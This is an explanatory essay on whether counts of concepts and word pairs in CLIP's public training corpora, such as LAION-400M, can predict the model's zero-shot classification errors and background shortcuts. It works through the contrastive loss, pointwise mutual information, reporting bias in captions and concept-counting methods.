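# Can concept counts in CLIP's training data predict its zero-shot errors and shortcuts?

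## How CLIP classifies images, and what its training data can be searched for

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a kind of neural network that scores how well a piece of text fits an image. OpenAI released the first CLIP models in 2021, after training them on about 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. Nobody had sorted these images into categories, but the models can still sort photographs into categories that a user makes up on the spot, which researchers call zero-shot classification. Some of the models' mistakes seem to come from what tends to appear together on the web. Part of the training data for CLIP-type models is public, and several research groups have counted what appears in it, hoping to explain a model's errors and perhaps predict them.

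### Two encoders and a list of captions

A CLIP model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector with the same number of entries. The usual way to compare the two vectors is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Training works on large batches of image-caption pairs. The computer calculates the similarity of every image to every caption in the batch, then adjusts both encoders so that each image scores higher with its own caption than with the others. In OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's plain-language introduction to the model, the exercise is to pick the right text for an image out of 32,768 randomly sampled ones. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, write out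 the loss, meaning the quantity that training tries to make small. For image $i$ it is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/T}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, and $T$ is a "temperature" that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. A second term does the same job starting from each caption. The formula contains nothing about which part of a picture a word refers to. If captions with "dog" often come with pictures of sand, then sand is useful evidence for "dog", and the encoders can lower the loss by using it.

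Once training is over, classification needs no further examples. Suppose someone wants to sort holiday photographs into dogs, seals and horses:

1. The user turns each class name into a caption: "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a seal", "a photo of a horse".
2. The text encoder turns the three captions into three vectors.
3. The image encoder turns the photograph into one vector.
4. The computer calculates three similarities, and the caption with the highest one wins.

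For a photo of a terrier on wet sand, the similarities might be 0.27 for dog, 0.25 for seal and 0.19 for horse (invented numbers), so the answer is "dog". The margin over "seal" is small, and "none of these" is not an option. OpenAI says the classifiers can also be sensitive to phrasing, and a common remedy is to average over many versions of each caption. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) uses 80 templates for one of its tests, including "a bad photo of the" and "a sculpture of the".

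"Zero-shot" means that the user supplied no labelled examples for the task, but the training data may still have contained many captioned images of the same concept, such as dogs. The term is therefore a little misleading, which is why *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) puts it in quotation marks.

CLIP-type encoders are widely used in 2026, often where users don't see them. Sarridis and colleagues list image retrieval, content moderation, recommendation and text-to-image generation as uses. Another big use is in language models that accept images. According to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026), the dominant way to build these is to attach a ready-made encoder to a language model, and for images that encoder is often CLIP or Google's closely related SigLIP. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal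 Large Language Models* (2026) compares newer CLIP-type encoders, such as SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP, for use in such models. Some models, such as Gemma 4 12B, now have no separate image encoder, and *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) examines these.

### The public corpora

Who trained a model, and on what data, determines whether anyone can search its training data for words like "dog" and "beach". The counting studies rely on a handful of public corpora. In most of them the caption is alt text, which a web page's maker attaches to an image for times when the image can't be shown, such as when a screen reader reads the page aloud. Alt text can describe an image poorly. For example, a shop's picture of a dog asleep on a cushion may carry only the cushion's product name. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, also warn of search-engine spam and incoherent lists of keywords.

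| Corpus | Image-caption pairs | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | Web images with heavily cleaned alt text |
| CC-12M | 12.4 million | The same approach with looser filters |
| YFCC-15M | 15 million | Photographs on Flickr, with text from the people who uploaded them |
| LAION-400M | 413 million | Web images with alt text, filtered by a CLIP model |
| LAION-2B (English part of LAION-5B) | 2.32 billion | The same approach with a slightly lower threshold |
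| Re-LAION-5B | 5.5 billion, all languages | LAION-5B after a safety clean-up |

Cleaning a corpus's captions changes its concept counts. *Conceptual 12M* (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) describes Google's two CC ("Conceptual Captions") corpora. In CC-3M, software replaced names with general words, so that "Harrison Ford" and "Calista Flockhart" both became "actor". A high count for "actor" in CC-3M is therefore partly a result of these replacements. CC-12M keeps most names but replaces those of people with a standard marker, which affected around a quarter of the captions. Its looser filters also let in many words that CC-3M's filters had almost entirely removed. CC-12M is less than four times the size of CC-3M, yet "jellyfish" went from 456 occurrences to 2,901 and "sumo" from 1 to 661. So a concept can be rare in a corpus because it is rare on the web or because a filter removed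 the captions it appeared in.

YFCC-15M is a subset that OpenAI selected from a collection of about 100 million Flickr items. The non-profit organisation LAION built its corpora from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, kept a pair only if OpenAI's CLIP gave the image and its alt text a similarity of at least 0.3. For the English part of LAION-5B the threshold was 0.28, and across all languages this step discarded around 90% of some 50 billion candidates. A pair with a fitting caption is therefore more likely to be missing if OpenAI's model failed to recognise the match, and concept counts in LAION include only pairs that this earlier CLIP model accepted.

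LAION distributes links and captions, and users download the images themselves. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some links in LAION-5B led to suspected child sexual abuse material, and LAION withdrew the corpus. LAION (2024) then released Re-LAION-5B, after matching the links against lists from child-protection organisations and removing 2,236 of them. It also removed a wider set of suspect or explicit material, about 1% of the original in one version and 3% in the other. These removals will hardly change the counts for "dog" or "beach", but they might change those for concepts that often appear near sexual content. A study from 2022 and one from 2026 may also not have searched quite the same data. Users must state their affiliation and agree to conditions to access the new versions.

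Connecting concept counts with model behaviour also requires models trained on these corpora. Most of those come from OpenCLIP, which is both open-source software for training CLIP-type models and a public collection of the trained models. In the LAION-5B paper, Schuhmann and colleagues used the software to train OpenAI's model designs on LAION-400M. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, their smallest model scored 62.9%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's. The collection has since grown a lot, and in 2026 Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 of its models, nearly all it held, trained on 24 different datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion pairs. Not all of those datasets can be inspected, since WebLI, on which Google trained SigLIP, is private.

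### Why OpenAI's own corpus is out of reach

OpenAI published its CLIP models but not the 400 million image-text pairs it trained them on. It did briefly describe how it collected the pairs, which was to search for pairs whose text included one of 500,000 queries and take up to 20,000 pairs per query. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, tried to rebuild the dataset from this description, but had to guess the source of the images and estimate some of the cut-offs for the query list. Models trained on their dataset, MetaCLIP, perform slightly better than those trained on OpenAI's data, which suggests that the method is roughly right, but we can't use it to find out how often dogs and beaches appeared together in the original data.

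The attempt did show how lopsided such data is before any balancing. In a pool of 1.6 billion pairs from Common Crawl, 114,000 of the 500,000 queries matched nothing. About 16,000 queries accounted for 94.5% of all matches, and many of the top ones were words like "of" and "in". Most concepts occur very rarely, a pattern known as the long tail. OpenAI's cap of 20,000 pairs per query reduced the share of common queries without removing matches for rare ones. LAION applied no such cap.

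People use LAION counts as a stand-in for OpenAI's because LAION is, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the most common basis for replications. I would be wary of relying on this substitution for individual concepts.

The two largest models from the comparison above have the same design but were trained on different data. They differ by under three points on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs that paid workers took of household objects in their own homes, OpenAI's model reached 69.0% and the one trained on LAION-400M reached 59.9%.

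### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that tended to appear with a category in the training data and influences the model's answer, but does not define the category. Suppose the model labels a photo of a dog on wet sand "seal". Wet sand doesn't define a seal, so if it tended to appear with seals in the training data and makes the model more likely to choose that label, it is a shortcut.

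A wrong answer alone doesn't show which cue misled the model. How often CLIP misclassifies dogs, which wrong label it gives them, and which cue misled it are separate questions. The error rate for dogs answers only the first, since it would be the same if CLIP labeled every misclassified dog a horse.

Which wrong answer CLIP gives depends partly on the list of classes. OpenAI had a CLIP model classify photographs of people using a list that included offensive classes such as "criminal" and "animal", and the model put about 32% of the people aged 20 or under into one of them. When OpenAI added "child" to the list, the figure fell to about 9%. The model and the photographs were the same both times, so counts in the training data alone could not explain the difference.

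The sand is only one possible cue. The dog may also have a sleek grey coat or be lying the way seals lie. To test whether the sand matters, one would have to move the same dog to a lawn and see whether CLIP's answer changes.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model handles its hardest cases. Sarridis and colleagues tested their models on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures that place a city or country type of car on a city or country background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. Two models with almost identical ImageNet accuracy (83.1% and 83.0%) scored 86.4% and 31.2%, each on its own worst combination of car, background and object. Guessing would score 50%, so the second model is systematically wrong on at least one combination. The score alone doesn't show how much of this is due to the background, the object or a general bias towards one of the two answers.

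Some cues are not objects or scenes, so counting concepts such as "dog" and "beach" would miss them. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) broke down the internal signals of several CLIP models and measured how much each contributed to an answer. They found hundreds of unexpected signals, with links to words that have two meanings, compound nouns and lettering visible in the image.

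### Pointwise mutual information

Raw counts of pairs have an obvious defect: common words turn up together a lot simply because they are common. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the observed number of joint occurrences with the number that independence would predict. For concepts $a$ and $b$,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of captions that contain $a$, and $p(a,b)$ the share that contain both.

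Suppose that in a made-up set of 400 million captions, 4 million contain "dog" and 2 million contain "beach". Those are 1% and 0.5% of the captions, so if the words were independent, 0.005% of captions, or 20,000, would contain both. If 60,000 actually do, that is 3 times the expected number, and the PMI is ln 3, or about 1.1. A PMI of zero means the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI means they appear together less often.

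Suppose "seal" occurs in 400,000 captions, and 20,000 of them also contain "beach", where chance predicts 2,000. These figures are also invented. The PMI is ln 10, about 2.3. "Beach" is more strongly associated with "seal" than with "dog" by PMI, but three times as many beach captions mention a dog. The two measures therefore lead to opposite predictions of the model's answer for an animal on wet sand, and anyone making that prediction would need a reason to prefer one of them.

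PMI is also noisy when counts are small. If two words each occur 10,000 times in the same 400 million captions, we would expect 0.25 captions to contain both by chance. A single caption containing both therefore gives a PMI of ln 4, about 1.4, which is higher than the PMI for "dog" and "beach", which is based on 60,000 captions. Qu and Xie limited their analysis of LAION-400M to words that occur more than 10,000 times, but such flukes can still occur above that threshold.

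### What a prediction would have to contain

Many cues and categories often occur together in training data without causing a shortcut. Finding a high count after discovering a shortcut therefore doesn't show that the count could have predicted it. To test whether counts of concepts and pairs can predict shortcuts, researchers would have to list the expected shortcuts from the training data alone, before examining the model's behaviour. Each entry would name a category, a cue and the direction of the error, for example that wet sand makes the model mistake dogs for seals. The researchers would then test the listed pairs and a comparable set of unlisted pairs, using images in which only the cue changes. The list would also have to predict shortcuts better than common sense does, because most people could guess that seals go with beaches without counting anything.

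## Why training on image-caption pairs turns co-occurrence into association

In the invented counts for the animal on wet sand, more "beach" captions mention a dog than a seal, but "beach" has a higher PMI with "seal" than with "dog". CLIP's training gives a reason to prefer PMI, because a model that minimized its loss would score each image-caption pair by its PMI, up to a constant. From this, one can derive how much a background should count as evidence for a name.

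### The score that minimises the loss

The CLIP loss has two halves, one starting from each image and the other from each caption. As before, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, and $T$ is the temperature.

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, worked out the best possible score for one such half three years before OpenAI released CLIP. They were training models to predict upcoming stretches of speech and other data, but the argument carries over to captions:

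1. Take an image $x$ and $N$ captions. One caption belongs to $x$, and the others come at random from the whole corpus.
2. If caption $y_i$ is the real one, the probability of getting this set of captions is $p(y_i|x)$ times the ordinary probabilities $p(y)$ of all the others.
3. By Bayes' rule, the chance that $y_i$ is the real one is that product divided by the sum of the same products for every candidate. Dividing top and bottom by $p(y_1)p(y_2)\cdots p(y_N)$ leaves

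$$\frac{p(y_i|x)/p(y_i)}{\sum_j p(y_j|x)/p(y_j)}$$

4. The loss is lowest when the model's own guess, $e^{s_{ii}/T}/\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/T}$, equals this. That happens when $e^{s/T}$ is proportional to $p(y|x)/p(y)$.

The logarithm of $p(y|x)/p(y)$ is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the image and the caption, and it does not depend on the batch size. The half of the loss that matches images to captions does not change if the score gains a term that depends only on the image. The half that matches captions to images does not change if the score gains a term that depends only on the caption. With both halves, the optimal score can differ from the PMI only by a constant. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) states this result for the full two-sided loss.

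CLIP isn't the only model linked to this ratio. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) traces it to an older method for learning word vectors from neighbouring words, and connects it with the somewhat different loss that Google used for SigLIP.

This is the PMI of a whole image and a whole caption. Nobody can compute it directly from counts, because most images occur only once. The PMI of "seal" and "beach" is much cruder, and relating the two PMIs requires some assumptions.

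### Why a common name has no head start

When CLIP classifies a photograph, it compares different captions for the same image. The PMI can be written as $\ln p(x|y)-\ln p(x)$, and the second term is the same for every caption. The ideal model therefore picks the caption under which the image is most likely, regardless of how often that caption occurs.

Suppose a blurry photograph is equally likely given the caption "dog" or the caption "seal", but "dog" occurs ten times as often in the invented corpus. An ordinary classifier trained on the same data to predict the most probable label would favour "dog" by 10 to 1, while the ideal CLIP model would score the two equally. To build an ordinary classifier from ideal CLIP scores, Uesaka and colleagues have to add the logarithm of each class's frequency, which zero-shot classification doesn't do.

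Real models seem to behave at least partly like this. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that the counts of ImageNet's classes in several corpora were notably uncorrelated with how often CLIP models predicted each class, unlike in models that learned from labels. Their explanation is that each training batch contains only some of the classes (about 600 of the 1,000 in a batch of 1,024 from their small dataset), so a rare class often doesn't have to compete with the common ones. When they trained an ordinary classifier against a random subset of classes at each step, its bias towards common classes shrank too. This explanation concerns the course of training, while the PMI result concerns where perfect training would end up, so both can be right.

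How often a model chooses a name is different from how accurately it uses it. If accuracy rises with concept frequency, on this theory the cause must be imperfect learning. Learning can be imperfect for several reasons, the simplest being a shortage of examples. The word "sumo" occurs once in CC-3M, and no method could learn from one picture which images are likely given that word.

The size of the vectors is another limit. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a review of this theory, cites a proof that vectors with $d$ entries cannot reproduce the PMIs exactly if the table of PMIs has a rank above $d+1$, which roughly means that it contains more independent patterns than the vectors can represent. I expect much of the resulting error to fall on rare concepts, because they contribute little to a loss averaged over all pairs, but the proof doesn't establish this. Uesaka and colleagues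 show that if every score is within $\Delta$ of the ideal, the loss of their classifier changes by at most $2\Delta$.

*A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) raises the more basic objection that the learned vectors cannot fully capture PMI, because the PMI of a pair that never occurs is minus infinity and cosine similarity cannot go below −1. This is correct, but it matters most for impossible pairs. With a temperature of 0.01, the scaled score can range from −100 to 100, and evidence of 160 to 1 takes up only about 5 units of that range. The paper also cites experiments in which getting closer to the true mutual information didn't improve the representations. Real scores may therefore depart from PMI without harm, and a forecast based on PMI needs testing on actual models.

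### A cow in the desert

Suppose that 80% of the images captioned "camel" show a desert, and that 0.5% of those captioned "cow" do. (These numbers are invented.) Now someone gives the ideal model a photograph of an animal in a desert, with "camel" and "cow" as the options. If the background and the animal's features are independent of each other once the caption is fixed, the comparison splits into two factors:

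$$\frac{p(\text{image}|\text{camel})}{p(\text{image}|\text{cow})}=\frac{0.80}{0.005}\times\frac{p(\text{animal's features}|\text{camel})}{p(\text{animal's features}|\text{cow})}$$

The first factor is 160, which means the desert background favours "camel" over "cow" by 160 to 1. The model will label a cow there correctly only if the cow's own features favour "cow" by more than that.

A sharp close-up might favour "cow" by 100,000 to 1, and "cow" still wins. A distant animal with its head down might favour "cow" by only 50 to 1, and then "camel" wins by 3.2 to 1. On a background equally common with both words, CLIP would label the same animal a cow. So the desert could cause many errors in one set of test photographs and hardly any in another. Counts might give the direction and size of the background's effect, but the number of errors also depends on how hard the animals are to recognise.

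The independence assumption affects only the second factor. Strictly, that factor should compare camels in deserts with cows in deserts. Cows in deserts may be lean and sandy-coloured, and so look less like typical cows than dairy cows do. Their features would then be weaker evidence for "cow" than those of cows in general, and the desert background would outweigh them more often.

A theorem by Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, looks at first like a contradiction. They show that whatever the captions leave out drops out of the ideal representation. If no caption ever mentioned the desert, the desert should then have no influence at all. But their model assumes that an image pins down all of its own contents exactly, so that nobody could mistake a cow for a camel. In that case the desert has nothing to add,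 and the PMI argument gives the same answer. The background becomes useful when the animal itself leaves some doubt. (Their proof is also for a simplified stand-in for the CLIP loss, which need not have the same optimum.)

Cai and colleagues also trained small networks on simulated data with ten properties, some of which the "captions" omitted. The omitted properties could not be recovered from what the networks had learned when all the properties were independent, but some became partly predictable from those the captions mentioned when the properties were correlated.

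By the same arithmetic, an ideal model favours "seal" over "dog" for the wet sand by 3.3 to 1, because 5% of the "seal" captions in the invented corpus contain "beach", compared with 1.5% of the "dog" captions. The larger number of "dog" captions doesn't affect this ratio. The difference between the two words' PMIs with "beach" (2.3 and 1.1) is the logarithm of 3.3. In general, subtracting two words' PMIs with the same cue gives the logarithm of the ratio that the ideal model uses, while comparing raw counts doesn't.

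### Three different co-occurrences

There is a flaw in that calculation, though. It uses captions that mention a beach, and what the model has in front of it is a picture of one. "Camel" and "desert" can occur together in a training pair in three ways:

- **Two words in one caption**, as in "camel caravan crossing the desert". A text search finds these quickly. Qu and Xie count pairs this way, and say that they are using the words as a proxy for what the images show.
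- **Two things in one image.** This includes a holiday photograph of camels on a sand dune with the caption "Morocco 2019", which does little to connect the word "camel" with anything.
- **A word in the caption and something visible in the image**, or word-image co-occurrence. Here the caption has to say "camel" and the picture has to show a desert, but the caption doesn't have to mention the desert.

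The ideal score depends on word-image figures, here the 80% and the 0.5%. In *SAGE*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the same effect with birds. If many pictures captioned "a photo of a landbird" have land in the background, the model may learn to match the caption to the land, and then label a waterbird on land a landbird. Their formal result assumes that the association is nearly certain, so it doesn't show how strong a co-occurrence must be to cause errors. The visible thing that the model matches to the caption doesn't need to have a name, and could be a trace that a particular camera leaves in the pixels.

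Counting which words appear together in captions can be a poor substitute for counting which words appear with which image contents. Suppose the corpus has 100,000 "camel" captions and 2 million "cow" captions. Suppose also that, when a picture shows a desert, people mention the desert in 5% of captions for camel pictures but 40% of captions for cow pictures, because a cow in a desert is more remarkable.

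| | "camel" | "cow" | Ratio of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with the word | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | |
| Image shows a desert | 80,000 (80%) | 10,000 (0.5%) | 160 to 1 |
| Caption also says "desert" | 4,000 (4%) | 4,000 (0.2%) | 20 to 1 |

The raw number of captions with both words is the same for the two animals. Word-pair PMI is a better measure because it is higher for "camel", but it gives a ratio of 20 to 1, compared with 160 to 1 for the word-image figure.

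Even 160 may be too low for the usual prompt. "A photo of a camel" doesn't mention a desert, so it most closely resembles captions that don't either. Among the pictures with such captions, 79% of those of camels and 0.3% of those of cows show a desert, a ratio of about 263 to 1. Because caption writers mention a desert when it is unusual but not when it is expected, the word "camel" alone becomes a stronger sign of desert, and the association becomes harder to find with a text search.

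### What captions leave out

Linguists call this kind of omission reporting bias. People rarely say what their audience would assume anyway. The phrase "people murder" is more common than "people breathe", so a program that used word counts to estimate how common activities are would rank murder above breathing. Captions also leave out a lot because they are short. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) reports that, in one set of densely labelled photographs, each caption mentioned on average 2.7 of about 8 main objects.

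In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (February 2026), Kamath, Hessel and colleagues looked for four things they expected caption writers to omit: where objects are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happens before or after. They searched LAION-2B and other corpora for keywords such as "right of". Because this search also finds phrases like "right of way", they checked 100 hits of each type by hand to estimate how many captions really described something of that type visible in the image. They then gave CLIP models multiple-choice tests on the same four things. One test shows two household objects and asks whether one is on, under, left of or right of the other.

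| Skill | LAION-2B captions with a keyword | Estimated genuine cases | Accuracy, small model (ViT-B/32) | Accuracy, larger model (ViT-H/14) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.3% | 0.1% | 30.6% | 26.0% | 25% |
| Counting | 8.8% | 1.7% | 43.4% | 60.0% | 11.1% |
| Negation | 0.8% | 0.1% | 11.5% | 13.2% | 25% |
| Before or after | 0.9% | 0.2% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 50% |

For comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of the captions. The models do by far the best on counting, which is the most common of the four skills in the captions. But four skills are too few to establish a trend, and the counting test was drawn from LAION captions, which may have helped. The models do worse than guessing on negation because they tend to ignore the word "not". Kamath and colleagues also compared 32 models trained on between 80 million and 2 billion pairs. More data and larger models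 helped somewhat with counting, very slightly with negation, and not at all with the other two.

The same study also tested whether people leave these things out because they are hard to put into words. Different groups captioned the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the standard instructions from COCO, a widely used set of captioned photographs, 2 of the 100 captions contained a genuine negation and 2 mentioned something happening before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. This suggests that people can describe them but mostly don't unless asked.

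Kamath and colleagues leave colours out of their tests because they argue, based on earlier research, that colours recombine easily. Models have little trouble with yellow bananas, for example, even though "yellow banana" is a less common phrase than "green banana" (presumably because everyone knows that bananas are yellow). The black of a pair of shoes looks much like the black of a horse, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other. "Before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so much less carries over.

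This makes it harder to forecast errors from word pairs. A word pair may be rare in captions because the combination is rare in the world, or because it is so common that nobody mentions it. Even a combination that is rare in the images may cause no difficulty if the model can combine what it has learned about the parts. But such a model could still learn a shortcut. It might recognise both yellow and green bananas and still mistake other yellow objects for bananas too often.

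Cai and colleagues found similar unevenness in LAION-400M, where the average colour in their list appears in 2.16% of captions and the average photo-editing effect in 0.0118%. They point out that these figures alone can't show whether something is rare in captions because people don't mention it or because it is rarely in the pictures.

### Do richer captions weaken the background's pull?

If CLIP associates the desert with "camel" because captions don't mention the desert, more detailed captions might weaken the association. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, analysed this in a model simple enough to solve. Each image consists of two numbers, one for the animal and one for the background. The animal's number is centred on 1 for cows and −1 for the other class, with a standard deviation of 1 because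 cows vary a lot in appearance. The background's number is close to 1 or −1 and hardly varies, because grass is mostly green. The background matches the class in nearly all training images but only half of the test images.

With linear encoders and a simplified version of the loss, the similarity of an image and a caption comes out as a weighted sum, and the weights are the covariances between image features and caption features in the training data. If the captions describe everything, the score for "cow" is about

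$$2\times\text{animal}+1\times\text{background}$$

The animal gets the larger weight because the captions describe what each particular cow looks like, so the animal's number in the image rises and falls with its number in the caption. On images where the background points to the wrong class, this model is right 69% of the time, compared with at most a third of the time for an ordinary classifier trained on labels.

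The advantage depends on what the captions describe. If they say "cow" without describing the cow's appearance, the animal's weight falls from 2 to 1, and accuracy falls to chance when the background is misleading. Describing the shade of the grass makes almost no difference. Xue and colleagues found the same pattern with handwritten digits on red and blue backgrounds, where the colour matched the class in 99.5% of the training images.

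Mentioning the background in captions can also help in another way. Suppose pictures captioned "tree" nearly always show green leaves, but some pictures of wolves have bare trees behind them. A caption that mentions both the wolf and the bare tree teaches the model that trees need not be green. In a second simple model, Xue and colleagues find a threshold for how often captions must mention such extra details. The model is always right on the test data above this threshold, and right at most half the time below it. If the misleading cue is as strong as the real one and the extra details are a third as strong, their formula puts the threshold at 50% of the details with 38 classes. If the misleading cue is twice as strong, the same threshold requires 254 classes. Such a sharp jump is surely a product of the simple set-up, but it suggests that occasional mentions may not be enough.

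Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They introduce CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs sorted by background, and argue that the CLIP objective gives no extra robustness to misleading backgrounds. Using Xue and colleagues' simplified loss and nearly the same two-number model, they prove that CLIP misclassifies most images with a misleading background.

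The two theorems don't conflict, because they make different assumptions about the background's strength. Xue and colleagues centre the background's number on 1 or −1, the same as the animal's. Wang and colleagues require it to be at least 1.5 when the animal's standard deviation is 1. One can put both values into Xue and colleagues' covariance rule. With a background of strength $m$ that almost always matches the class in training, the score for "cow" becomes

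$$2\times\text{animal}+m\times\text{background}$$

For a typical cow on the wrong background, the animal's number is 1 and the background's is $-m$, so the score is $2-m^2$. When $m=1$, the score is 1 and the model is usually right. When $m=1.5$, the score is −0.25 and accuracy on such images drops to about 45%. The score reaches zero at $m=\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and the range of $m$ that Wang and colleagues assume starts just above that value.

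So their theorem shows that CLIP can fail when the background is strong enough. It doesn't compare CLIP with ordinary training, and the claim that the objective adds nothing rests more on an experiment. Wang and colleagues gave each of nine object classes a background colour that matched it 80% of the time, then fine-tuned CLIP models on these images. Some captions named only the object, and others also named the background colour. Neither kind of caption made the models noticeably more robust than ordinary fine-tuning on labels.

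But Xue and colleagues' first model predicts much the same. A caption that names only the object is effectively a label, and adding the background colour still doesn't describe what this particular object looks like. A fairer test of their theory would vary how fully the captions describe the objects. Xue and colleagues ran a similar test on real photographs from COCO and Conceptual Captions, training a small network on top of frozen encoders. When they replaced the captions with bare labels, the models became less robust.

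The quantity $m$ is the hardest to account for when forecasting, because a count can show that grass was visible in a million pictures of cows, but not how strongly the model represents the grass compared with the cow.

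## How concepts and pairs are counted in hundreds of millions of examples

Nobody has labelled every image in LAION-400M, so researchers can't directly calculate, for example, what share of "camel" captions go with pictures of deserts. Instead, they search the captions for words or use another neural network to label the images. Three studies from 2024 and 2025 did this in different ways, and their methods can give quite different counts for the same concept.

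### Searching captions and images

Udandarao and colleagues chose their concepts from the tests whose results they wanted to explain. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, of which 17 are for classification, 2 for matching images with captions and 8 for generating images. For classification, the concepts are the class names, including objects ("goldfish"), scenes ("abbey") and activities ("brushing teeth"). For the other tests, they are the nouns in the captions or prompts. "Tiger" is on the list because it is an ImageNet class. The count for it works like this:

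1. Software finds the nouns in every caption and reduces them to their dictionary forms, so that "tigers" becomes "tiger". This step is called lemmatisation. For each word, the software stores a list of all the pairs whose captions contain it, and the length of the "tiger" list is the caption count.
2. An image tagger called RAM++ gives every image a probability of containing a tiger. If the probability reaches 0.7, the pair goes on a second list, whose length is the image count.
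3. The pairs that are on both lists make up the matched count.

When a concept has several words, the software looks up each word separately and keeps the captions that contain all of them. "A snake on the road at night" therefore counts as a caption for "night snake", a species of snake. The image search removes this error only if RAM++ can distinguish night snakes from other snakes.

*Open-Set Image Tagging with Multi-Grained Text Supervision* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAM++, an image-tagging model trained on up to 14 million captioned images, using 4,585 tags that occur often in captions. It scores each tag separately, so an image can receive many tags or none, whereas zero-shot CLIP picks one label. It can also score concepts outside its tag list from written descriptions. Udandarao and colleagues had GPT-4 write these descriptions, for example that a tench is a freshwater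 fish with a greenish or brownish body.

RAM++ is less accurate on concepts outside its tag list, and 508 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are outside it. Huang and colleagues measured mean average precision, which is 100 if, for every tag, all the images that show the tagged concept score higher than those that don't. RAM++ scored 72.4 on the ImageNet classes in its list and 55.0 on the others, slightly below OpenAI's CLIP (58.6). Huang and colleagues think their training set was too small to cover such rare categories. So the tagger is probably least reliable for rare concepts, where a few hundred wrong tags distort the count most.

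RAM++ also isn't independent of the models and data it is used to study. It uses the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, and it was trained partly on CC-3M and, in the larger version, CC-12M, both of which Udandarao and colleagues tagged with it. If jungle scenes make RAM++ more likely to tag a tiger, the count of tigers in jungles would be too high, and the same bias in a CLIP model would appear to confirm that count.

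The process is also slow. Tagging LAION-400M, which takes up 9.4 terabytes, needed 2,070 hours on a single GPU machine, and building the caption index needed 7,200 hours on a single CPU server.

### Synonyms, tiger sharks and Tiger Woods

Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, used only the captions, which for LAION-400M take up about 60 gigabytes. They put more effort into working out what the words mean:

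1. They asked ChatGPT for common ways of referring to a tiger. The answers included "Panthera tigris".
2. A plain text search found every caption that contained any of these names. For all of ImageNet's classes together, it took five hours to retrieve 400 million captions from LAION-2B.
3. The language model Llama-2 then read each caption and judged whether "tiger" in it meant a large, striped Asian cat. This step removes captions about tiger sharks and Tiger Woods.

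The third step depends on how the concept is defined. "Samoyed" can mean a dog breed or a people of northwestern Siberia, and some definitions of the dog work better than others. For each concept, Parashar and colleagues downloaded 32 image-text pairs and tried definitions until more than 85% of the captions that Llama-2 kept were correct. Because they chose the definitions using the same pairs, accuracy on the rest of the corpus may be somewhat lower.

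Five invented pairs show how the methods differ. The table assumes that the tagger and Llama-2 make no mistakes.

| Caption | Image | Caption index | Matched count | Parashar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tiger resting in the shade" | Tiger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Panthera tigris, adult male" | Tiger | No | No | Yes |
| "Ranthambore 2019" | Tiger | No | No | No |
| "Tiger shark near the reef" | Shark | Yes | No | No |
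| "Tiger Woods on the 18th" | Golfer | Yes | No | No |
| Total | 3 tigers | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The caption index counts three pairs, which is the correct total, but only one of them shows a tiger. The matched count includes no wrong pairs but misses two of the three tigers. The pair captioned "Ranthambore 2019" arguably shouldn't count anyway if the goal is to predict associations with the word "tiger".

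### PMI for 236 million word pairs

Qu and Xie count pairs of words, using only the captions. After lemmatising the captions of LAION-400M and removing words like "the", they kept the 21,718 words that occur more than 10,000 times, which can form about 236 million pairs. They don't separate a word's different meanings, so the count for "tiger" includes the cat, tiger sharks and Tiger Woods. They also reduce class names to their last word, so "King Charles spaniel" becomes "spaniel".

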